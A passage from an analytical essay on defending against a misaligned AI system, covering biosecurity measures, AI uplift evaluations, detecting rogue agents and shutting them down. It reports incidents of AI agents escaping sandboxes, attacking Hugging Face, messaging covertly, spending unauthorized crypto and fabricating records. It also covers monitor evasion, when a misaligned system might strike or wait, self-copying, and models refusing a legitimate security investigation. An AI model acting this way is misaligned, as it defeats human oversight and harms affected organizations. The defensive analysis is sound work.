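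Esvelt estimated that the United States could sequence wastewater at all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, or about $3 million per site. The yearly total is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A basic worldwide version, limited to major airports, might cost tens of millions. He expected these 2022 prices to fall because most of the money would go to sequencing, which was quickly getting cheaper.

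An early warning can gain defenders a lot of time. If infections double every four days, noticing the disease at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 gives them almost four more weeks. AI could help analysts tell a dangerous virus from a harmless microbe that is also spreading. But governments have to pay for the sequencing before there is an outbreak, share the results with one another, and act on an alarm while hardly anyone is ill. Acting that early may be the hardest, especially if previous alarms were false.

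Once scientists know the new virus's sequence, they can develop a quick test for it. Esvelt thinks that testing everyone in an affected region daily could control most such diseases, but only if the test detects infection before people are most contagious, and if most infected people are willing to isolate. Influenza often passes from one person to the next in about two and a half days, which is probably too fast for even the best testing and contact tracing. He therefore also suggests a phone app that would warn people when a friend of a friend of a friend is infected, so they can be careful before the disease reaches them.

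AI may speed up test design, but factories would still have to produce hundreds of millions of tests. Workers who would lose a week's pay by staying home may also choose not to get tested, so sick pay could matter as much as the test for achieving Buterin's 3-fold reduction.

### Masks, filters and lamps

If an outbreak gets out of control, some people must still provide food, water, power, policing and health care. Esvelt estimated that this would take about a tenth of the US population. He wants these workers to have powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask. The respirators would have to be comfortable enough to wear through a working day and protect the wearer even if the mask fits badly. In 2022 nobody had developed a cheap respirator that met his standard, although he thought doing so probably wouldn't require any fundamental advance.

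He expected a stockpile to cost less than $300 per person equipped. Covering a seventh of Americans, which allows for a broader definition of essential work, would cost about $15 billion. AI could help engineers design the respirator, but governments would have to order it years before anyone needed it. Workers would also have to trust the respirator enough to go to work during a pandemic while most other people stayed home.

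Filters and ventilation protect people who do nothing at all, which is their great attraction. In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus in the air is proportional to

(rate at which people breathe it out) ÷ (rate at which the room loses it).

Suppose ventilation and other losses clear a building's air three times an hour. Getting Buterin's 4-fold reduction would require raising this to 12. Airliners exceed 20 when their ventilation is on, and Esvelt notes that passengers were considerably safer from Covid-19 there than in other indoor places. But he says bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy. Ventilation also does less for two people talking face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before it mixes with the rest of the air.

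Germ-killing lamps might fill that gap. *Far-ultraviolet light*, with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometers, destroys viruses and bacteria but doesn't penetrate the outermost layer of human skin or eyes. Esvelt reports that each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter reduces infectious germs by about 90%. The studies he reviewed suggested that the light was very safe, but there were few of them.

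How useful the lamps are depends on how much light people are allowed to receive. In 2022 an American body of workplace safety experts allowed 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin a day, while an international commission allowed 23. Spread over an eight-hour day, the American limit comes to about 1 millijoule a minute, enough to kill 90% of the germs every minute or two. Under the international limit, killing 90% takes 20 to 40 minutes, which may be longer than a conversation lasts.

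Esvelt put the cost of suitable lamps at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters. He cited an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the US economy about $2,000 per worker in 2017. If ten people work in that space, disease costs their employer at most $20,000 a year, so the lamps pay for themselves only if they prevent at least half of the illness. LEDs could eventually be much cheaper, but he thought their efficiency would have to improve at least 50-fold first.

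AI could speed up the work on LEDs. It can do less to speed up the safety studies or the trial Esvelt proposes. In that trial, a company would install lamps at all its sites, switch them on at a random half, and compare infections over a year. When Esvelt wrote, nobody had tested how well the lamps reduce transmission among people. Most of this work counts toward the installation time *P* in the timing condition, so defenders have good reason to begin the trials before they have better AI.

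### Vaccines and the limits of immunity

Scientists can already design a vaccine within a day of learning a virus's genetic sequence, so AI can save little time at that step. Testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution take much longer. Governments of the leading industrial countries have aimed to have a vaccine within 100 days. But according to Esvelt, 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. He expects a deliberately released virus to spread even faster.

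Slowing the spread of the disease would make a 100-day vaccine far more useful. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and each round of infection takes five days. With a reproduction number of 4, the disease could in principle reach everyone on Earth in a little over nine weeks. If the reproduction number were 1.5, the round ending on day 100 would add about 330,000 cases. That would be a serious epidemic, but most people would still be uninfected when the first doses arrived. Filters and tests can therefore be worth having even if they don't get the reproduction number below 1.

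A more ambitious hope is to have vaccines ready that work against whole families of viruses. AI might help most here, since finding such a vaccine is a scientific problem. Esvelt supports developing them but doesn't want to rely on them, because decades of work have not produced an HIV vaccine, and an attacker could look for a disease that known vaccines don't stop. Any vaccine also needs trial volunteers and people willing to take it.

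Ordinary immunity might not help at all against *mirror life*. Proteins and DNA can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each. A mirror organism would use the opposite hand. Nobody has made one, but scientists worry that the immune system might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium, because it recognizes molecules partly by their shape. Filters and protective suits should still keep the bacterium out, since they don't depend on recognizing its molecules, but they can't protect farmland. Buterin says his case for biological defense doesn't cover mirror life. He thinks mirror life couldn't give an attacker a sudden, clean victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against it, but he doesn't describe the defense.

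### How much AI adds to the threat

The best public experiment found that AI models from 2025 gave beginners little help in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models with certain safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

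People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. When the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might make a real project harder, and its participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Much better models have come out since, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is mainly relevant to a misaligned system that has to rely on unskilled helpers, and such a system might be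 able to hire skilled ones.

Anthropic's assessments cover more recent models and more expert users, and they use two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

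On September 1, 2026, Anthropic said it was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed the lower threshold, as a precaution, and concluded that it hadn't crossed the higher one. The model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and tended to make mistakes only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusions three weeks later. In November the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold either.

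In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the November decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. In one of the company's exercises, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects somebody to find a way around the models' weaknesses eventually, and isn't convinced that this kind of testing would reveal it in advance.

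His doubt seems justified. A model that improves a little with each release can look safe every time until somebody gives it better tools. The assessments also depend heavily on the judgment of a company that wants to sell the model, and they mostly measure how well AI helps people. The same poor judgment would hinder a misaligned system running its own project, but the system could make many more attempts than a team of experts with a deadline. The developer with the best safety grade published these assessments. If the fifth company skipped such tests, there may be nobody who knows which threshold its system had crossed.

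The same abilities are useful for defense. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Anthropic reports that the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists in other fields, and that seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Safeguards against misuse can keep this help from the people who need it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they had stopped too much harmless work. The model still refused work in fields such as virology, which vaccine researchers need as much as attackers do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organizations doing biomedical research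 can apply for the version with looser safeguards. The fifth company's system wouldn't need anyone's approval to do such work. If the four careful companies want vaccine laboratories to have their best models during an outbreak, they should vet those laboratories before it starts.

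## Noticing a misaligned system in time

A misaligned AI system may do nothing visible until it attacks, whereas an epidemic makes people ill, so somebody will notice it eventually even if nobody tests the wastewater. The four careful companies have three chances to notice the fifth company's system, with different people holding the evidence each time: while the company is building it, after the release, and once it starts breaking into things.

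| What to detect | Who could see it | What they can look at | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous project in development | The developer, cloud providers, governments | Test results, large orders for computing, chip sales and electricity use | Outsiders don't have the test results, and a cloud provider may not know what its customer is training |
| A released system that is misaligned | The developer, users, other firms' AI systems that deal with it | Its conversations, actions and written reasoning | Records from copies running on somebody else's servers |
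| An attack under way | The owner of the network, security firms | Strange logins, unusual traffic, missing data | Which AI is responsible, and what it wants |

Governments can track chips and electricity themselves, but for the other two they mostly depend on what companies tell them.

In July 2026, two companies each had half the evidence about the same attack. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had the models' written reasoning but wasn't running its monitors on those tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous AI system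 had carried out the attack, but didn't know which model it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on July 20. A careless company might not have kept such records or looked at them.

### How long the known cases went unnoticed

| What the AI did | When it began | When somebody noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email assistant deleted messages without its user's approval | February 23, 2026 | At once | The user |
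| OpenAI's agents left one another messages during training and tests, though they were supposed to work alone | May 12 | One team saw some of it in late May, and a security alert on July 19 led to a full investigation | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it | June 26 | September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | By July 13 | Hugging Face |

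People seem to notice a misaligned system fastest when they feel the loss. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, saw her inbox emptying and ran to her computer to stop it. The stolen cryptocurrency consisted of test tokens with little real-world value (Grigera Naón, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, 2026), so probably nobody missed them. A misaligned system could gather resources most quietly by taking things nobody was watching.

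Hugging Face took about two days, over a weekend, to notice the intrusion. Several security tools had raised alarms, but nobody treated them as urgent enough to piece together while the attack was running, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the technology firm noze's summary of the company's later technical report. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

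OpenAI's response was also delayed partly because people didn't pass on what they had seen. One team noticed the messages in late May, about seven weeks before the security alert. When the agents overloaded an internal service in early July, the people who handled the outage didn't realize what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The alert came 68 days after the first message.

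The agents didn't raise the alarm either. Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety groups that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals didn't alert any humans to the attack.

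By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that the latest, from October 6, was public within ten days. This may mean detection has improved, since OpenAI now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluations. But an October incident that takes three months to find couldn't be on the list yet.

Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched its records widely after the Hugging Face attack and then warned more than 100 organizations. Most of these cases are therefore public because one developer searched for them and reported what it found. The fifth company could have had just as many incidents and still list none.

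### What to watch for

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies drew up lists of things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven *indicators*, which are behaviors that could signal a coming loss of control. An *indication* is evidence that an AI has behaved in one of these ways.

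| Indicator | What the AI does | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own goals while appearing aligned | Gaps in its written reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Different behavior toward people who are easier to influence |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Different answers in tests and in everyday use |
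| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Old behavior returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, data, tools or human help without permission | Unexpected network connections, odd requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend | Good results in training, harmful ones in new situations |
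| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becomes less aligned | Subtle changes in truthfulness, changes to the model that nobody recorded |

Most of these signs are in the developer's own records or show up only when somebody compares many conversations. The main exception is resource acquisition, because the owner of a server can spot a strange connection without knowing anything about the AI behind it. This makes it the most useful of the seven signs for the four careful companies, which can't inspect the fifth company's system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that deceptive AI may go unnoticed for longest in countries with little money for testing and audits, so a misaligned system might look for servers there first.

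One scale sorts the evidence into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has seen any of the behaviors, and at level 1 they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in everyday use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 is a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 people have lost control and their corrections no longer work.

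The levels are a sensible start, but they can understate or overstate the danger. The Hugging Face attack came out of a controlled test, where signs of trouble count only as level 1, yet the agents were inside another company's servers three days after the tests resumed. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this sort of behavior. Those are enough indicators for level 4, though the assistant was nowhere near taking over anything. Level 0 is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that there is no danger or that nobody has looked for it.

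### Too many alarms

Suppose people run a billion agent sessions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. That gives

1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000

false alarms a day. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, after which they are expected to pause the activity. At half an hour each, 100,000 alarms would take 50,000 hours, a full working day for 6,250 people. If ten sessions a day really belonged to a hostile system and the monitor caught nine, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real. Somebody who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss that one too.

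Even correct alarms would mostly be about assistants that overstepped by mistake. SmarterArticles cites researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon who found that agents went beyond their users' permission in 19.2% of test runs. At a hundredth of that rate, a billion everyday sessions would still include about 1.9 million oversteps, and a monitor would have to pick out the few that are signs of a misaligned system.

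AI can do much of this sorting, or *triage*. Suppose a second AI reads every alarm, dismisses 99.9% of the false ones and passes on 90% of the real ones. About 108 alarms then remain, eight of them real, and seven people can check them. Hugging Face found its intruders in a similar way, using a language model to sort security signals and connect related ones. AI agents then went through the attack log in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days.

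Triage can begin before an alarm is raised. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, and then to assess whether ChatGPT caused it. This might catch a rude or unhelpful model, but it would probably miss a misaligned one that pleased its users.

The triage AI would dismiss about 99,900 alarms a day that nobody else reads. If it were misaligned, or had the same blind spot as the first monitor, the hostile sessions would be among them. Random checks wouldn't help much, because if one of those alarms was real and people reread 200 a day, they would have a 0.2% chance of finding it. Planting a hundred known attacks among the alarms is a better test, provided the AI can't tell which ones people planted. The AI also has to read private conversations and stolen passwords, so both it and whoever runs it must be trustworthy enough to handle them.

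Hugging Face had trouble getting that help. The commercial models it tried first, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, refused to analyze the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. GLM-5.2 was therefore more useful here than Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic has a much better safety grade than Z.ai. Careful developers who want to help with detection should arrange for investigators to get past such safeguards before an attack happens.

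Monitoring might have stopped this attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors after studying this incident, so they might do worse on a new one.

### Finding out who did it

In 2025, RAND ran an exercise about what a government would do if it noticed an attack but didn't know who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The players were senior officials advising the US president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first half, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. In the second half, a week later, the players learn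 that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the other 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first half they had no information about who was responsible, and the best response depended on who it was. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and that the United States should prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The government couldn't mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

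The players also lacked the means to find out whether an AI was responsible. They noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and that the government would need the owners of the affected networks to hand over data. Even if they had known it was an AI, they would still have wanted to know whose it was and whether somebody had released it on purpose.

They recommended that the government develop the ability to analyze AI systems and trace attacks quickly, perhaps with the AI companies' help. Before any crisis, they also wanted it to have backups for critical infrastructure, communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, a private channel to China, and a detailed plan. Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of military command systems and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Many players thought an effective response might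 be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it does in the second half.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how hard it is to find out, because its designers withheld the answer. The Hugging Face attack tells us more about the difficulty. The company's staff worked out within days that they were dealing with an AI, but they seem to have assumed that somebody was directing it. They discussed whether "the attacker" had used a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open one. Nobody had told the agents to attack, and Hugging Face learned this only because OpenAI investigated its own models and admitted what they had done. If the fifth company didn't do the same, investigators might spend weeks looking for a criminal gang or a foreign government.

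### Whether failed attempts will give warning

People who are hopeful about detection often expect dangerous systems to try something harmful before they are capable enough to succeed. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In response, it paused some of its training and moved staff to safety work, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, also calls the incident a major warning shot, but suggests it might be the last one we get.

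The opposing view is that a capable system waits, like the rebels in Karnofsky's comparison. If so, the failures people see come from systems too weak or too impatient to hide, and may be a poor guide to how a patient one would behave. OpenAI's agents fit the description of a weak or impatient system well. While trying to cheat on a test, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a service that OpenAI itself ran. Catching agents this careless took 68 days, so one that was trying to stay hidden could presumably last much longer.

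But waiting is risky for a system that its developer may soon replace, as the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of taking over if it acts now and a 60% chance if it waits two years. Waiting is better only if its chance of still being around by then is more than

5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8%.

Developers often replace their models within months, so the odds would be worse than that for many systems. A system that acted now would fail 95% of the time, and people would have a chance to learn from the failure.

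This seems to me the best reason to expect some warning, but it depends on how much the system would lose by being replaced. It would lose little if it expects its successor to share its aims, since the successor could act instead, or if it has copies outside the developer's control. In the invented case, the fifth company's system has such copies within a week, so the pressure to act early would ease just as people lost track of the system.

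A failed attempt also helps only if somebody notices it quickly. In the earlier example of a developer that switches everything off after one caught attempt, the risk of catastrophe never exceeded 10%. Now suppose the system can make ten more attempts, each with the same 2% chance of success, before anyone understands what the first caught attempt meant. The risk rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 26%.

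People also have to act on a warning once they understand it. A forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, counts three warning shots at the company, starting with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. Fixing one kind of misbehavior evidently didn't prevent the next. But OpenAI knew that the models were its own, whereas the fifth company could read about a break-in in the news and conclude that someone else's AI was responsible.

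## Stopping a system that is already loose

After people find out whose system it is, they still have to switch it off. How hard that is depends mostly on whose computers it is running on.

| Where the system runs | What stopping it takes | Who can do it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its developer's data center | Ending its programs or cutting the power | The developer or the data center's operator | The stop mechanism fails, or copies have already left |
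| On rented or stolen computers | Finding each machine, closing accounts, wiping disks | Cloud providers, the machines' owners, banks, police | The system moves faster than people can find it |
| Across many countries | The same work in many places at about the same time | Many governments and companies together | One of them refuses or is slow |

In the invented case, the fifth company has less than a week before its system moves from the first row to the second. Until then, the other four companies can only urge that company or its government to act.

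### While the system is still in the data center

OpenAI faced the easiest case on September 20, 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was testing an agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access. The agent found that it could reach the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of website addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm.

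That delay may not matter much if an agent is only asking a chatbot questions, but it could be far too long if a system is copying itself. Suppose a system's weights fill a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, and it has found a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second. Sending one copy takes

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes, so it could send 11 copies before anyone stopped it.

Afterward, OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models until it had tightened its security. A company short of money would find such a pause much harder.

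A model that already has customers is also harder to switch off than a training run. Stan reports that large models run in data centers around the world, that engineers design these so no single failure can stop the service, and that the developer may not control all of them. The design that keeps the service running after a fire in one building also makes it harder to shut down the whole service on purpose.

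The July attack on Hugging Face was also a fairly easy case, since OpenAI was running the agents and could move to shut them down once it knew about them. Hugging Face couldn't do that. It had reported the break-in to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

### On other people's computers

The developer's off switch doesn't work on copies running on somebody else's servers. A cloud provider can close the account that rents a server, and the owner of a hijacked server can disconnect it and wipe its disks. Once they know which server is running a copy, neither step is difficult or requires an AI as capable as the one they are removing.

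Microsoft rents out computing power, and its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that providers try to find such customers sooner by checking who is obtaining very large amounts of computing, who ultimately controls that access, and whether later activity suggests a break-in or serious misuse. A misaligned system that hired people to pose as a small trading firm would have to get through these checks. The paper also recommends that high-risk systems have a *safety brake*, a tested control outside the AI that can pause, isolate or end what it is doing. A brake would help in the developer's data center, but a system on stolen servers has no reason to install one.

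Defenders don't have to remove every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the system makes them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each makes one more every day, and defenders remove 60% of the total each evening. The next morning there are

1,000 × 2 × 0.4 = 800,

and after about a month almost none are left. If defenders remove only 40% each evening, there are 1,200 the next morning and more than 200,000 after a month. As with an epidemic, a modest improvement in the response can decide whether the number grows or shrinks. It might come from a cloud provider that answers its phone at night.

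Inactive backups would be the hardest copies to remove, because they do nothing suspicious. If the system had hidden 100 backups and defenders had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would have only a 37% chance of finding them all. But a backup can't start itself, so if defenders removed every running copy and everything set up to start a backup, the rest would be harmless until someone ran one.

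### Three last resorts

The search could fail, leaving the system spread around the world. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, considered what the United States could do then. His RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), assumes that an AI has spread worldwide or probably will, and that officials have concluded it is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe for people and for the US government.

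Vermeer examined only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He therefore left out cutting the power to particular data centers, isolating parts of a network, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. He also left out missile strikes and microwave weapons, which looked hard to use worldwide. His conclusions are about the third row of the table, so they don't show that the ordinary measures in the first two rows would fail.

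The most drastic measure is to explode a nuclear warhead high above the ground. The resulting *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* creates a sudden voltage in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field tenfold, and large computing centers may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do without setting one off.

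It would also take a lot of warheads. Each explosion produces a field above 75% of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150,

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might take this for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulse could wreck power grids that people needed, while the AI restored itself from backups or carried on with shielded robots. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials know where the AI is running, he thinks cutting the power there would probably be better.

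Shutting down the internet is less violent but may be no easier. Vermeer describes three ways to do it.

The large companies that run the internet's backbone could make most of the internet unreachable by no longer announcing which addresses they can reach. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, but many are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a full list. Automatic systems might also reverse the change.

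Officials could instead shut down the 13 root servers at the top of DNS. This looks more feasible because only 12 organizations run them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also save the numerical addresses it needs and do without the directory.

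The third way is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest of these buildings, along with important undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 of these buildings and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private lines. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible with today's infrastructure.

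Shutting down the internet could disrupt hospitals, banks and traffic systems, and the AI's copies would still be running when the shutdown ended. People would have to find and remove them without the internet. The four careful companies' systems would lose their connections too, so a shutdown would take away much of the help that aligned AI could give.

### Sending AI after AI

Sending a good AI after a bad one is the measure closest to the hope that good AI can stop bad AI. Vermeer considers two kinds of tool for this, both with narrow abilities and little or no freedom to choose their own goals.

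*Digital vermin*, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would compete with the misaligned system for computing power. They would copy themselves onto the machines it uses and run pointless calculations. Suppose a server divides its time equally between its owner's program and the misaligned system. If eight vermin programs arrive, each of the ten programs gets a tenth of the time. The misaligned system slows to a fifth of its previous speed, but so does the owner's program, which might be running a hospital's pharmacy.

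The vermin would need to break into machines that the misaligned system might already have secured, and keep changing themselves as it tried to remove them. A clever opponent could easily remove vermin that were too simple to adapt, but their makers might be unable to remove vermin that adapted well. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch, but he treats it as optional because stopping the misaligned system might matter more than cleaning up afterward, and because that system might find the switch and use it.

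A *hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the misaligned system and delete them. If it worked, it would do less damage than vermin, because machine owners could keep running their programs. But its task is harder, because it must break into machines, recognize and defeat an opponent that keeps changing its methods, and remain under human control or reliably aligned throughout.

Vermeer suspects the hunter may not be able to do all of this. A hunter that waits for people to approve each step may be too slow to catch a system that acts without approval. If people let it choose its own targets and methods, they have released a second AI that breaks into computers and resists removal. Another AI could supervise the hunter, but that might hold it back in the same way.

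Wei Dai's chess example raised the same problem. The problem is smaller if the AI hunting the loose system is aligned, as the invented case assumes the four companies' systems are. But the hunting AI's developers would have to be confident of its alignment during an emergency, with little time to test it on the job it was about to do.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though he calls them highly speculative. He also suggests combining the measures. The hunter would go first, because a hunter that travels through the internet can't reach its targets after a shutdown. The internet shutdown would follow, to keep the surviving copies from spreading, and a nuclear pulse would come last. Even this combination might fail, and he concludes that governments should plan together beforehand, look for better tools, and above all prevent such a crisis.

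In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a related distinction between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. In the first case, he recommends containing and neutralizing the AI. For the second, he recommends investing immediately in making society harder for an AI to attack, because nothing people did after losing control would restore it.

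### A hunter that doesn't have to break in

Much of the danger in Vermeer's hunter comes from its need to break into other people's machines, which would also be illegal in most countries. Owners could instead install a defensive AI before an attack, as they already do with antivirus software. It would have access to the machines it protects and wouldn't need to spread by itself.

In *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build* (August 2025), Ali Nouri calls for a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like in a particular system, notice deviations, and respond before a person could. At an electricity substation, for example, a model could spot strange voltages or an unfamiliar program before any equipment broke. Banks already use similar tools to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

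Nouri wants the government to fund these models, because he thinks ordinary chatbots aren't suitable for protecting a power grid. He also wants independent tests to show which ones work, a say for the people who run the systems, and help for small utilities, schools and local governments that lack technical staff. Finally, he recommends protecting the defensive models against tampering. An attacker who took over a hospital's defensive model would control a program that already has permission to shut things down.

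He was writing mainly about people who misuse AI, but a substation can reject an unfamiliar program whether a person or an AI sent it. The idea works less well against a system that behaves like a normal customer. If the fifth company's system rents servers, pays its bills and runs programs that look like everyone else's, there may be nothing abnormal to notice.

### What governments had prepared by late 2026

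In the July 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments and developers had no shared way of recognizing a loss of control, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

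They recommended that governments agree on a definition and warning criteria, track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports, and give employees of AI companies a safe way to raise concerns. Developers should decide in advance who takes over when an incident gets worse, practice the handover, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. OpenAI's failed automatic stop suggests that developers should also test these measures.

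Sixteen months later, governments had mostly produced proposals. In the United States, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Stan, the Homeland Security secretary could order developers to do so. Senator John Kennedy's bill, which another senator blocked in September, would leave the switch with the companies. It would do little about the fifth company, because the managers there don't know that anything is wrong.

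California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that month telling officials to advance a kill switch for leading models and to check regularly that it works. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that neither California's later recommendations nor the federal proposals were law on November 23. It also criticizes the proposals for not defining what evidence would trigger a shutdown, much the same gap that Somani and colleagues had found. Three days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reported that Lieu still hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress met.

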